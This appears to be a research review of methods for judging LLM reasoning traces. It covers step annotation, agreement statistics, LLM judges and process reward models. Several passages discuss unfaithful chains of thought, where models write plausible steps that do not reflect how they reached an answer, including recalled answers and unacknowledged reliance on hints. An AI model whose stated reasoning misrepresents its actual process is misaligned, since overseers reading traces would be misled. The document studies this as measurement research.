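# Evaluating the quality of reasoning traces: annotation, causal ablation and cheap internal signals

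## What a reasoning trace is and what it can be judged for

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Much of the literature calls it a chain of thought, or CoT. Models write traces mainly because doing so improves their answers. Developers also use traces to train models, users read them as explanations, and some researchers propose that people or other models read them to oversee AI systems. All these uses depend on the trace being good, which can mean that it is a sound argument, that it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer, or that its individual steps affected the answer.

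Take a small problem. Pens cost $4 for three; you buy 12 and pay with $20; what change do you get? A model might write:

- (S1) 12 / 3 = 4 packs.
- (S2) 4 × $4 = $16.
- (S3) Check: 4 × 3 = 12 pens.
- (S4) $20 − $16 = $4.

The answer and every step are correct. If the model instead wrote "4 × $4 = $18" in S2 and left the other steps unchanged, S4 would still subtract 16. This $18 variant contains a false step, but the written argument never uses it, and the answer is still correct.

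### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next; these are called token probabilities. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the trace and the answer, and nothing in it marks the last "$4" as a conclusion.

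In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers. Every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the computation for the current one, with a weight for each earlier token. When the model writes S4, attention can bring in the "16" from S2, but it can also bring in the "12", the "three" and the "$4" directly from the question. So the presence of a step in the trace does not show that the model used it.

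*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), argues that writing steps helps a language model get around its fixed depth. Each run of the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-after-step computation it can do before the next token, however hard the problem is. A written intermediate result goes back into the input, and the next run can start from it. The guide cites Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical result that, under idealised assumptions, a transformer (the standard design for language models) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps.

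On this basis, the guide treats reasoning as a kind of search, in which the next step and the decision to stop both depend on the results of earlier steps. It distinguishes reasoning from two other ways of reaching a right answer, memorization and comprehension. Memorization means reproducing training text almost exactly. The guide uses "comprehension" in a rather special sense, to mean using learned associations that survive paraphrase but need no chain of steps. A model trained on ten thousand pack-and-change problems could plausibly answer the pens question correctly in any of these three ways.

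Training does not necessarily teach a model to produce sound traces either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that prominent published recipes mostly reward the outcome. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, rewards a correct answer and the right output format without directly considering the content of the trace. Such rewards favour any text that helps the model get the answer, even if the text is not a correct derivation.

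### Cutting a trace into steps

Most methods score steps rather than whole traces, so they need a rule for where each step ends. The usual rules are to split the trace after every sentence or at every blank line. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that these rules can give steps of very uneven size, because a model's formatting habits depend on the data its developers tuned it on.

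Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. Some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They therefore removed all the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones at more logical places, and discarded the few solutions whose final answer changed in the process.

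*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence into two steps when its clauses do different jobs. If a sentence gives 17 as the value of x and then announces a double-check, the first half is a calculation and the second half is a plan. Divided this way, the traces of QwQ-32B, an open model trained for long reasoning, averaged 455.6 steps per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Unlike the pens trace, traces this long contain false starts and changes of mind, so the definitions below are harder to apply to them.

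### Groundedness, logical validity, coherence and utility

Lee and Hockenmaier found the field's vocabulary in disorder and sorted its criteria into four.

A step is grounded if it is true to the query, meaning the question and any documents that came with it. A step that gives the price of three pens as $5 is ungrounded if the query gives a different price.

A step is logically valid if it is free of error and follows from the question and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two traditions for judging this. In factual and commonsense tasks, researchers ask whether the earlier steps entail the new one or, more loosely, whether the new one avoids contradicting them. In mathematics and formal logic, they ask whether the calculation or deduction is correct. S2 in the $18 variant is invalid because four times four is not 18. S4 is harder to judge. Its arithmetic is correct and it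 follows from the question, but it contradicts S2, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it passes. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by marking only the earliest error. They give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies correct algebra to the wrong number, which leaves it unclear whether the later steps are correct.

Nwadike and colleagues give two ways to turn step verdicts into a score. Let there be N problems, let trace j have Tⱼ steps, and let vⱼₜ be 1 if step t passes the check and 0 if it fails. Then:

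- Step validity rate: SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ
- Verified solution rate: VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ

The first measure averages the share of good steps. The second counts only traces in which every step passes, because a single zero makes the product zero. If an annotator fails only S2, the $18 variant scores 3/4 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Merging S1 and S2 into one step lowers the first score to 2/3, even though the text of the trace is the same. Comparing step validity rates between models therefore requires steps of matching size.

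A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. If S2 is deleted from the original trace, no earlier step supplies the 16 in S4. S4 is then incoherent but still logically valid, because a reader can work out the 16 from the question. How much a writer may skip is partly subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a trivial-looking premise, that a part of something is present in that thing, which one annotation project counted as necessary and another did not.

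A step's utility is how much it raises the chance of reaching the correct answer. Some researchers measure it as progress, by checking whether the step belongs to a known solution. Others estimate the probability of reaching a correct answer from that step, which requires only an answer key. S3 is true, grounded and coherent, but it probably has little utility because it checks the number of pens, which S1 had already established. Checking the price would have been more useful, at least in the $18 variant.

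A trace can also be useful without being logically valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on iGSM, a family of synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step of a trace. They trained one model on correct traces and another on lightly scrambled traces, at a 10% setting. On the hardest problems, the scrambled-trace model answered 60.1% correctly and the clean one 58.0%, although none of the traces that the scrambled-trace model wrote passed the checks. A third model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, scored 17.4%, about what it would get by answering zero every time. The scrambled traces therefore seem to have helped the model even though they were not valid arguments.

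### Faithfulness and causal importance

None of the four properties shows how the model arrived at its answer. Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects what the model relied on to reach that answer. The causal importance of a single step is how much the answer would change if that step were absent or different.

A reasoning step can be faithful and causally important without being logically valid. Suppose a model internally computes four times four as 18, writes 18, subtracts it from $20 and answers $2. The trace faithfully reports the model's computation, but the multiplication is wrong. That step has high causal importance and negative utility because it changed the answer for the worse.

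A step can also be causally important without being faithful. Suppose a model redoes the price calculation in its activations while writing S3, so that deleting S3 makes it get the pens problem wrong. S3 would then be causally important, but it would not be faithful, because its text is about counting pens and does not reflect the price calculation the model was relying on.

Authors use these words in conflicting ways. The table draws mostly on Lee and Hockenmaier's comparison of terms.

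| Word in the literature | What authors mean by it | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Agreement of the text with the query and the earlier steps | Groundedness and logical validity |
| Faithfulness | Accurate representation of the model's internal process | Faithfulness |
| Hallucination | Text that is nonsensical or departs from its source | Logical validity, coherence and groundedness |
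| Hallucination | Only text that the source does not support | Groundedness |
| Factuality | Agreement with reliable sources | Groundedness, often leaving out the numbers in the question |
| Informativeness | New information that helps to derive the answer | Utility |

Lee and colleagues use "faithful" in yet another sense, to describe an error that carries through to a wrong final answer. The meaning of "validity" also varies. Puduppully and colleagues use a program that checks the names, inputs and arithmetic of each step but not the choice of operation, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can count as valid and still end in a wrong answer.

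### Correct answers from faulty traces

Solutions like the $18 variant, with a correct final answer but an error along the way, are common. In ProcessBench, which Lee and Hockenmaier cite for this, experts found an erroneous step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models released in 2024 or earlier.

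A newer figure for much stronger models is lower. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models got the right answer in 154 traces, and 24 of those, about 16%, contained a reasoning error. In 22 of the 24, the error was outside the main argument or the conclusion was robust to it. In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. One of these questions asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model reasoned about an amplitude instead and answered "down", which was correct because the frequency also goes down.

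The 51.8% and 16% figures can't be compared directly because they come from different subjects, different models and different rules for what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues told their experts to count missing justifications that affect a solution's soundness, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false because the model left out the proof. Graders find more errors in the same text under Zheng's stricter rule, but nobody has applied both rules to the same traces.

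In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants graded over 5,000 model-written proofs. When a correct answer counted only if the proof was also correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. A correct answer can therefore be much stronger evidence of correct reasoning from one strong model than from another of the same year.

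Other measurements agree on the direction. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models flagged an average of 0.99 defects per trace, 0.17 of them fatal, in nemotron-3-super's correct solutions to the 2026 AIME. In its wrong solutions, the panel flagged an average of 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. These counts omit any defects the panel missed and include any it flagged by mistake. Puduppully and colleagues avoid this problem by checking traces with a program. Their clean model was trained only on correct traces, and on problems like those in its training set, right answers and logically valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models are small and the problems artificial, so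 this rate is a poor guide to the rate in a frontier system. The results do show that training on clean data doesn't guarantee valid traces behind correct answers once the problems are harder than those in the training set.

Lee and colleagues mapped which steps build on which others in 1,260 traces from five models. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps never fed into a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The $18 variant is thus typical of what happens to errors in long traces. However, language models did most of the mapping from the text alone. An error counted as unused if no later step visibly built on it, which doesn't show that the model made no use of it.

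### Two models, one trace

Some faulty traces suggest that the model had the answer before it had an argument for it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. They often found what they call Miracle Steps, where the correct expression appears without a derivation after confused or failed attempts. To find out where it came from, they made the model answer directly, without a trace, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

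AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues consider memorization from training a likely contributor. Having an answer among the top 64 candidates falls far short of knowing it, but it does give a model an answer to jump to.

Two models could both write the original trace for the pens problem, S1 to S4, word for word. The first works out 16 while writing S2 and uses it to compute the answer in S4. The second was trained on the problem and recalls the answer, $4. It writes the steps because text of this kind usually has them, and it would have answered $4 whatever S2 contained. Here is the argument that even a careful reader cannot tell from the text alone which trace is faithful.

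1. Anyone who judges by reading alone has only the question, the trace and the answer to go on.
2. All three are identical for the two models.
3. So the reader has no ground for judging the two traces differently.
4. Faithfulness depends on what a model relied on, and the two models relied on different things.
5. The first model's trace is faithful and the second model's is not.
6. Therefore any definite verdict the reader gives is wrong about one of them.

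The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The second is the most natural one to doubt, because such a pair of models may not exist. The results of Mang and colleagues make the recalling model plausible but don't prove that any particular trace was produced that way. The fifth premise is a simplification, because a real model might partly recall and partly compute the answer. Faithfulness would then be a matter of degree, and the reader's error would be smaller.

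Even without certainty, a reader who assumes that the model computed its answer will usually be right if nearly every model that writes such a trace computes the answer. To know whether that condition holds, the reader needs evidence from outside the traces about how often models compute the answer and how often they recall it.

The argument also weakens on hard problems. If a problem needs more sequential computation than one run allows, and its solution was not in the training data, then a model that solves it very probably relied on the tokens it wrote. The scrambled traces in iGSM are a reason not to conclude that it used them in the way their wording suggests.

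Reading a trace can still catch visible contradictions. A reader of the $18 variant can see, without access to the model, that S4 does not use the total in S2. Such cases are common in some settings. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 traces in which models had got a counting task wrong. In 434 of them, the final number could not have come from the visible reasoning. These traces contained no arithmetic, broke off, contradicted their own answer, or only confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

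A mismatch between a trace's steps and its answer is evidence that the trace is unfaithful, but a trace that reads smoothly may be unfaithful too. Even a mismatch is not conclusive. The model that wrote $18 may have had 16 in its activations and written the wrong token, in which case the multiplication in S2 did produce the answer even though its printed result did not. Puduppully and colleagues make the general point that their invalid traces do not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

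Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but don't think evaluators should therefore ignore them. They would rather measure faithfulness and improve it. They also argue on practical grounds that developers of many frontier systems do not share weights or activations, so the written trace is the only evidence of the reasoning process available to most outside researchers.

### Three families of method

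Researchers judge traces in three broad ways. In annotation, a reader labels the trace. The reader can be a person, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's trace) or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step. In causal ablation, researchers remove, alter or block part of a trace, or the computation behind it, and measure the effect on the answer. They often measure this over many rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a partial trace up to a final answer. The third way uses internal signals, which are scores computed from the model's token probabilities, attention or activations, usually in one pass over the trace. Some of these scores come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

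*Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes grading published claims by how far they go down this road. At Level 0 a paper reports only whether answers are correct. At Level 1 it also shows the traces but does not test them, which the guide regards as weak evidence for reasoning. At Level 2 it checks the steps, preferably by mechanical means such as arithmetic or proof checkers, with an LLM judge as a weaker fallback. The $18 variant passes Level 0 and fails the Level 2 check. The two models in the thought experiment both get full marks at Level 2. To separate them the guide recommends an extra measure, the intervention faithfulness rate:

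- IFR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σᵢ fⱼᵢ

Here Iⱼ is a set of changes to steps of trace j that should affect the answer, and fⱼᵢ is 1 if change i has the expected effect. For example, if we replace 16 with 15 in S2 and let each model continue, the computing model should now answer $5, while the recalling model should still answer $4.

### Reliability and measurement validity

Any of these methods can lack reliability or measurement validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another annotator applies it. It has measurement validity if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. This differs from logical validity, which is a property of a reasoning step.

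Reliability depends heavily on the question an annotator has to answer. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators score the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. The researchers also asked for a coherence rating but dropped it because 92% of the ratings were identical. When nearly all ratings are the same, annotators agree, but their ratings do little to distinguish one trace from another.

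Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of them. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and p is about 5%. But their errors may not be independent. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and both judges may overlook a very subtle one. When they do, they agree, and the estimate of p comes out too low.

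A measurement can therefore be highly reliable and still have poor validity. Checking the final answer against a key is almost perfectly repeatable, but it is a poor measure of logical validity because it passes the $18 variant every time. Similarly, a reader who always rates the pens trace as faithful is perfectly consistent but wrong about the model that recalled the answer.

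## Step labels from human annotators

The most direct way to judge a trace is to have people read it and label its steps. Researchers also train and test automatic graders on these labels, so mistakes or odd conventions in the labels carry over into the graders.

The organizers of a labelling project first divide the traces into steps. They then write instructions that define an error, and decide whether annotators should label every step or stop at the first error. They usually assign several annotators to each trace and settle disagreements by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or a ruling by one more person. All of these choices affect the labels. For example, the debatable S4 in the $18 variant of the pens trace needs a label only if annotators continue past the first error.

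Labels also depend on the rule for doubtful cases. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle familiar puzzles, told annotators to lean towards marking an error when a step looked insufficiently justified. Yeadon and colleagues told their physicists roughly the opposite, so careful annotators in the two projects could label the same trace differently.

### PRM800K, REVEAL and ProcessBench

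Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K to train a grader for mathematics solutions (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They avoided the segmentation problem by training the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. Labelers then marked each step positive, neutral or negative, using definitions that mix logical validity with utility. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, which, read literally, includes a correct calculation that is too big a leap to check easily.

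In the first phase of PRM800K, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers compared alternative next steps and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, they read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but were rated highly by their current grader, so only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions ended in a correct answer. The error rate in PRM800K is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model made mistakes. The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and filtering leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

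Before the second phase, Lightman and colleagues gave each labeler 30 test questions and admitted only those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. This is a fairly loose test of agreement between labelers, because two people who each scored 75% could have missed entirely different questions and so disagreed on half the test.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, which is built from questions that need both outside knowledge and inference. Annotators treated each sentence as a step and first recorded whether it was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs, and inferences against the question and the earlier steps. The researchers made these separate tasks because the two kinds of judgement can interfere with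 each other. For example, a trace might give a wrong population for Texas and then conclude that Texas has more people than California, which follows from the trace's figures. The comparison passes on logical validity even though the population step fails on groundedness.

Thirteen annotators labelled REVEAL, with five labels and five written justifications for each judgement. If fewer than three of the five agreed on any label for a step, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole trace into a separate set of borderline cases. They moved 18% of traces, which left 1,002 traces with 3,360 steps in the main set.

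Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics for ProcessBench and required them to pass an examination first. The annotators still hesitated over olympiad problems they did not know how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues had given their labelers only the final answers, because they feared a reference solution would bias the labelers towards one way of solving the problem.

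Three experts read each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three experts never agreed. Among the solutions they kept, all three initial experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Across the whole dataset, all three agreed on about 66% of the kept solutions, or roughly 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones.

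Discarding disputed traces makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the dataset easier to grade than real traces. ProcessBench tests graders only on solutions about which at least three experts could agree.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who labelled steps at random would still agree on some of them, and they would agree often if both called most steps correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

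- κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two annotators label 100 steps. Both call 85 of them correct and 5 wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling five of those correct. Then pₒ = 0.90. Each annotator has called 90 steps correct and 10 wrong, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they instead agree that 45 steps are correct and 45 are wrong, and disagree on the other 10 in the same way, they still agree on 90% of steps, but pₑ falls to 0.5 and κ rises to 0.80.

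Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement and can be used with more than two annotators. The annotations in REVEAL and *PHANTOM RECALL* may have been about equally reliable, although the two papers report agreement differently. REVEAL's annotators reached an alpha of 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on inferences, while *PHANTOM RECALL* reports 90.7% average agreement. Because 87.5% of the inferences in REVEAL's main set were correct, an alpha of 0.46 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 88%.

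Jacovi and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Of the 52 disputed inference steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference and 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step. When annotators disagreed about facts, it was most often over how much world knowledge to use and where to draw the line between two rating categories. The researchers think better instructions would remove some of these disputes.

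Annotators sometimes notice the same features in a trace and disagree only about its overall label. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators classify the style of traces as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. One trace was about whether "you ought to recycle the bottle" implies "you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home". It included the logical rule that allows the inference, but then rejected the conclusion because nobody had permitted incineration. One annotator labeled the trace everyday and the other labeled it mixed.

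The annotators also ticked boxes for explicit signals: logical expressions, appeals to what people would normally understand, and statements of uncertainty. When the researchers rebuilt the overall labels from these boxes, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for a reasoning model, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for a non-reasoning model of the same family. The result supports asking annotators narrow questions, at least where a trace contains explicit signals. However, the study used only 34 responses per model. If chance agreement was between 0.3 and 0.5 under both schemes, the rise to 0.48 comes from three to five more matching responses. The labels also describe style, so the gain may not apply to judgements of correctness.

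### Labelling long traces

The early datasets contain short solutions: REVEAL's traces average 3.4 steps, and even ProcessBench's olympiad solutions average fewer than ten. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench to cover the longer traces of reasoning models. It has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens.

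He and colleagues considered individual steps too numerous and often too trivial to label, so they had GPT-4 group them into sections, one for each sub-task. Traces had an average of 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, helped towards the right answer, contained an error or reflected on earlier work. They also marked the first faulty step in each faulty section. On average, 27% of sections were redundant and 67.8% of reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. Both shares may be lower in ordinary traces, because the researchers selected traces likely to contain errors.

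Agreement between annotators tends to fall as traces get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the step with the critical error in logs of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.674 on another with longer logs and more code. The difference could be due to the code as much as the length.

Annotators who disagree about where an error lies are sometimes only one step apart. In the physics pilot of Yeadon and colleagues, agreement on the first faulty step rose from 43% to 64% when labels one step apart counted as agreement. Their main study compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models. Where both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disputes without knowing which side had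 proposed which label. He did this for 16 of the 24 traces that were finally labelled as having a correct answer but a reasoning error. The study's finding that 16% of correct answers had faulty reasoning therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Newer projects focus human effort on traces that language models label differently. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about sound recordings, two language models labelled each trace first. Where the models agreed, people only spot-checked the traces, and two human reviewers agreed on the position of errors over 95% of the time. Where the models differed slightly, two people independently labelled every trace. *GRACE* (2026) built its test set of 437 traces from cases on which model judges had disagreed. Human annotators still reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether each of the 2,044 steps was grounded in the supplied text.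 This suggests that cases on which models disagree can be fairly clear to people, at least when the evidence is in the supplied text.

### Errors that the model later corrects

In long traces, unlike most short ones, annotators must decide whether a mistake that the model corrects still counts as an error. Suppose the model writes "4 × $4 = $18" in S2, continues "No, that is $16" and then subtracts 16 as before. The published schemes, applied literally, give different labels to this trace.

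| Scheme | "4 × $4 = $18" | "No, that is $16" | "$20 − $16 = $4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, second phase | Negative | No label | No label |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error | No label | No label |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Incorrect | Undefined | Undefined |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Error | No error | No error |
| *AutoPRM* (2024) | First significant error | Incorrect | Incorrect |

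The last row comes from human annotators' labels for baseline graders in *AutoPRM*, a paper on training graders. Under its rule, every step after the first significant error is incorrect, so even the correction counts against the trace. A grader trained on many such labels could learn to penalise a model for correcting its mistakes. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, annotators used a separate label, "cascading error", for a step that inherits an earlier mistake. The final subtraction would not get this label because it uses the corrected total.

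When the annotators in the physics pilot discussed their labels, they disagreed most about abandoned attempts. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that separates a bad plan from a false statement. If a model applies conservation of energy correctly and then drops it because it doesn't help, that isn't an error, but applying it incorrectly is an error even if the model later drops the approach.

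This rule seems right for judging logical validity, since "4 × 4 = 18" is wrong even if the model later corrects it. But it doesn't show whether the error affected the answer. Lee and colleagues found that most errors in reasoning models' traces never feed into the final answer, and they attribute many of these unused errors to backtracking. In DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share was 89.3% or 89.7%, depending on which of two models they used to map the connections between steps. A first-error label on a long trace may therefore point to a step that had no visible effect on the answer. Recording both the error and whether the model retracted it would be more informative, and DeltaBench comes close to this by labeling errors and reflections separately.

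### Redundant step or useful check

Under the PRM800K instructions, S3 in the original pens trace is probably neutral, because it is correct but makes no progress. REVEAL's annotators would probably have labeled it relevant, as they did 98.6% of all steps. Lee and Hockenmaier found a definition in the literature under which a step is redundant if removing it does not affect the reasoning. S3 is redundant by that definition, because S4 needs only the price from S2.

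But a check can be worth making even if it finds no mistake. If S1 had given five packs, S3 would have come out at 15 pens and exposed the error. Annotators will call S3 redundant if they judge it by what it contributed to this trace, but useful if they judge it by what it could have caught. The instructions need to specify which standard to use.

The same problem occurs between projects. Lee and Hockenmaier's trivial premise, about a part being present in the whole, comes from WorldTree V2, a collection of science explanations. Dalvi and colleagues (2021) marked it as necessary, while Ott and colleagues (2023) marked it as not necessary. Neither label has to be a mistake, because Dalvi and colleagues built trees in which premises must entail each conclusion, and such a tree plausibly needs premises that a human reader would skip.

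*PRO-Step* (2026) gives a rough idea of how unstable such judgements are by comparing one model's step labels with a stronger model's on questions that required searching for documents. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up just 10% of the comparison. Both labellers were models, so human annotators might agree more closely.

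### Time and cost

Few labelling projects report how much work their annotation took. Jacovi and colleagues report that annotating each step took 300 to 600 seconds. If that is one annotator's time, five annotators need 85 to 170 minutes in total for an average REVEAL trace of 3.4 steps. ProcessBench annotators did about 3.5 readings for each solution the project kept. If every discarded solution took five readings, the total, including discarded solutions, was about 5.6 readings per kept solution.

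Annotation work grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, while QwQ-32B's AIME traces average 455.6 steps. Labelling every step of a thousand such traces once would take about 456,000 labels, more than half the number in PRM800K. At 300 seconds a step, one annotator would need 38 hours for a single trace. Many of these steps are short and would take less time, but an annotator also has to check each step against the earlier ones. A 10-step trace contains 45 pairs of steps and a 456-step trace about 104,000, so contradictions get harder to find as the trace grows, even though no annotator compares every pair.

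Stopping at the first error saves time on faulty traces, especially since many of the errors in ProcessBench come early, but annotators must still read correct traces to the end. Labelling sections instead of steps reduces the number of labels, but not the amount of text to read. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 traces because there was not enough expert time for the rest.

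### What annotators can and cannot establish

Human labels are good evidence of logical validity and groundedness if the annotators know the subject and have clear instructions for doubtful cases. The question, the trace and the supplied documents contain everything annotators need to make these judgements. If an annotator marks "4 × 4 = 18" as wrong, they can show why, and a colleague can check their reasoning.

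Labels cannot show which computation produced the answer. Even if five experts agreed on every label in the pens trace, they could not tell whether the model had computed the change or recalled it. The style labels of Ozeki and colleagues have the same limit, because a model may write out a textbook proof of an answer it reached another way. Some benchmarks, such as FaithCoT-Bench, nevertheless include expert labels of faithfulness.

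Annotators have better evidence for judging faithfulness if an experiment has already established what caused the answer. The *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* describe a project in which researchers add to each question a hint that points to an implausible wrong answer, and keep only the cases where the model gives that answer. They infer that the model relied on the hint. A language model then labels passages of the trace as faithful or unfaithful, and human annotators mark its labels correct, incorrect or unsure. For a passage labelled faithful, the annotators read the trace to check whether the model states or clearly implies that it is following the hint. The evidence that the hint caused the answer comes from the experiment.

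## Language models and trained graders as annotators

Human labelling is too slow for most uses of traces, so researchers usually grade them with LLM judges or process reward models (PRMs). Like human annotators, these graders assess only the text, so they cannot determine whether the model relied on a step.

### How an LLM judge grades a trace

The researcher writes a prompt containing the question, the trace and instructions that define an error. The judge model replies in a fixed format, and a program extracts the verdict. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats.

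In whole-trace grading, the judge returns one verdict or score for the entire trace. For the $18 variant of the pens trace, it might return "incorrect" without identifying where the problem is.

In a first-error search, the program numbers the steps and the judge returns the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it finds none. For the $18 variant, the judge should return 2.

In step-by-step grading, the program calls the judge separately for each step, giving it the question, the earlier steps and the step to grade. The judge receives nothing that comes later, so a correct final answer cannot affect its grade for an earlier step. However, each call makes the judge reread all the earlier steps. A trace of n steps takes n(n + 1)/2 step-readings, so the work grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, unless the software stores and reuses its earlier computation.

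### How developers train and use a PRM

A PRM is usually a language model with a small extra component, called a head, attached to its final layer. At the end of each step, the head turns the model's activations into a score. Developers train the PRM on traces with labelled steps. If step t has label yₜ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the PRM gives it a score of pₜ between 0 and 1, a standard penalty is:

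- −[yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

The penalty is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and very large when the PRM is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the PRM's weights to reduce the total penalty.

The labels used to train a process reward model (PRM) may come from people who judge whether each step is correct, as in PRM800K, and the PRM then learns to score logical validity. They may also come from rollouts that estimate how often a correct answer follows each step, in which case the PRM learns to score utility.

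Developers have tried labels that take fewer resources to produce, with mixed results. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that labels favouring steps that move a model towards the known answer led to better error detection than rollout labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained without step labels that beat an LLM judge by 8 to 14 points on the different parts of ProcessBench. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on machine-guessed labels did very badly on the same benchmark, and a PRM with large-scale step supervision did best overall.

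A trained PRM reads the trace once and scores every step. Suppose it gives the $18 variant scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.60. A program finds the first error by taking the first step that scores below a threshold such as 0.5, which here is S2. It rates the whole trace by either the product of the scores, 0.056, or the minimum, 0.10. The product penalises long traces. A 456-step trace in which every step scores 0.99 has a product of about 0.01, which is lower than the $18 variant's.

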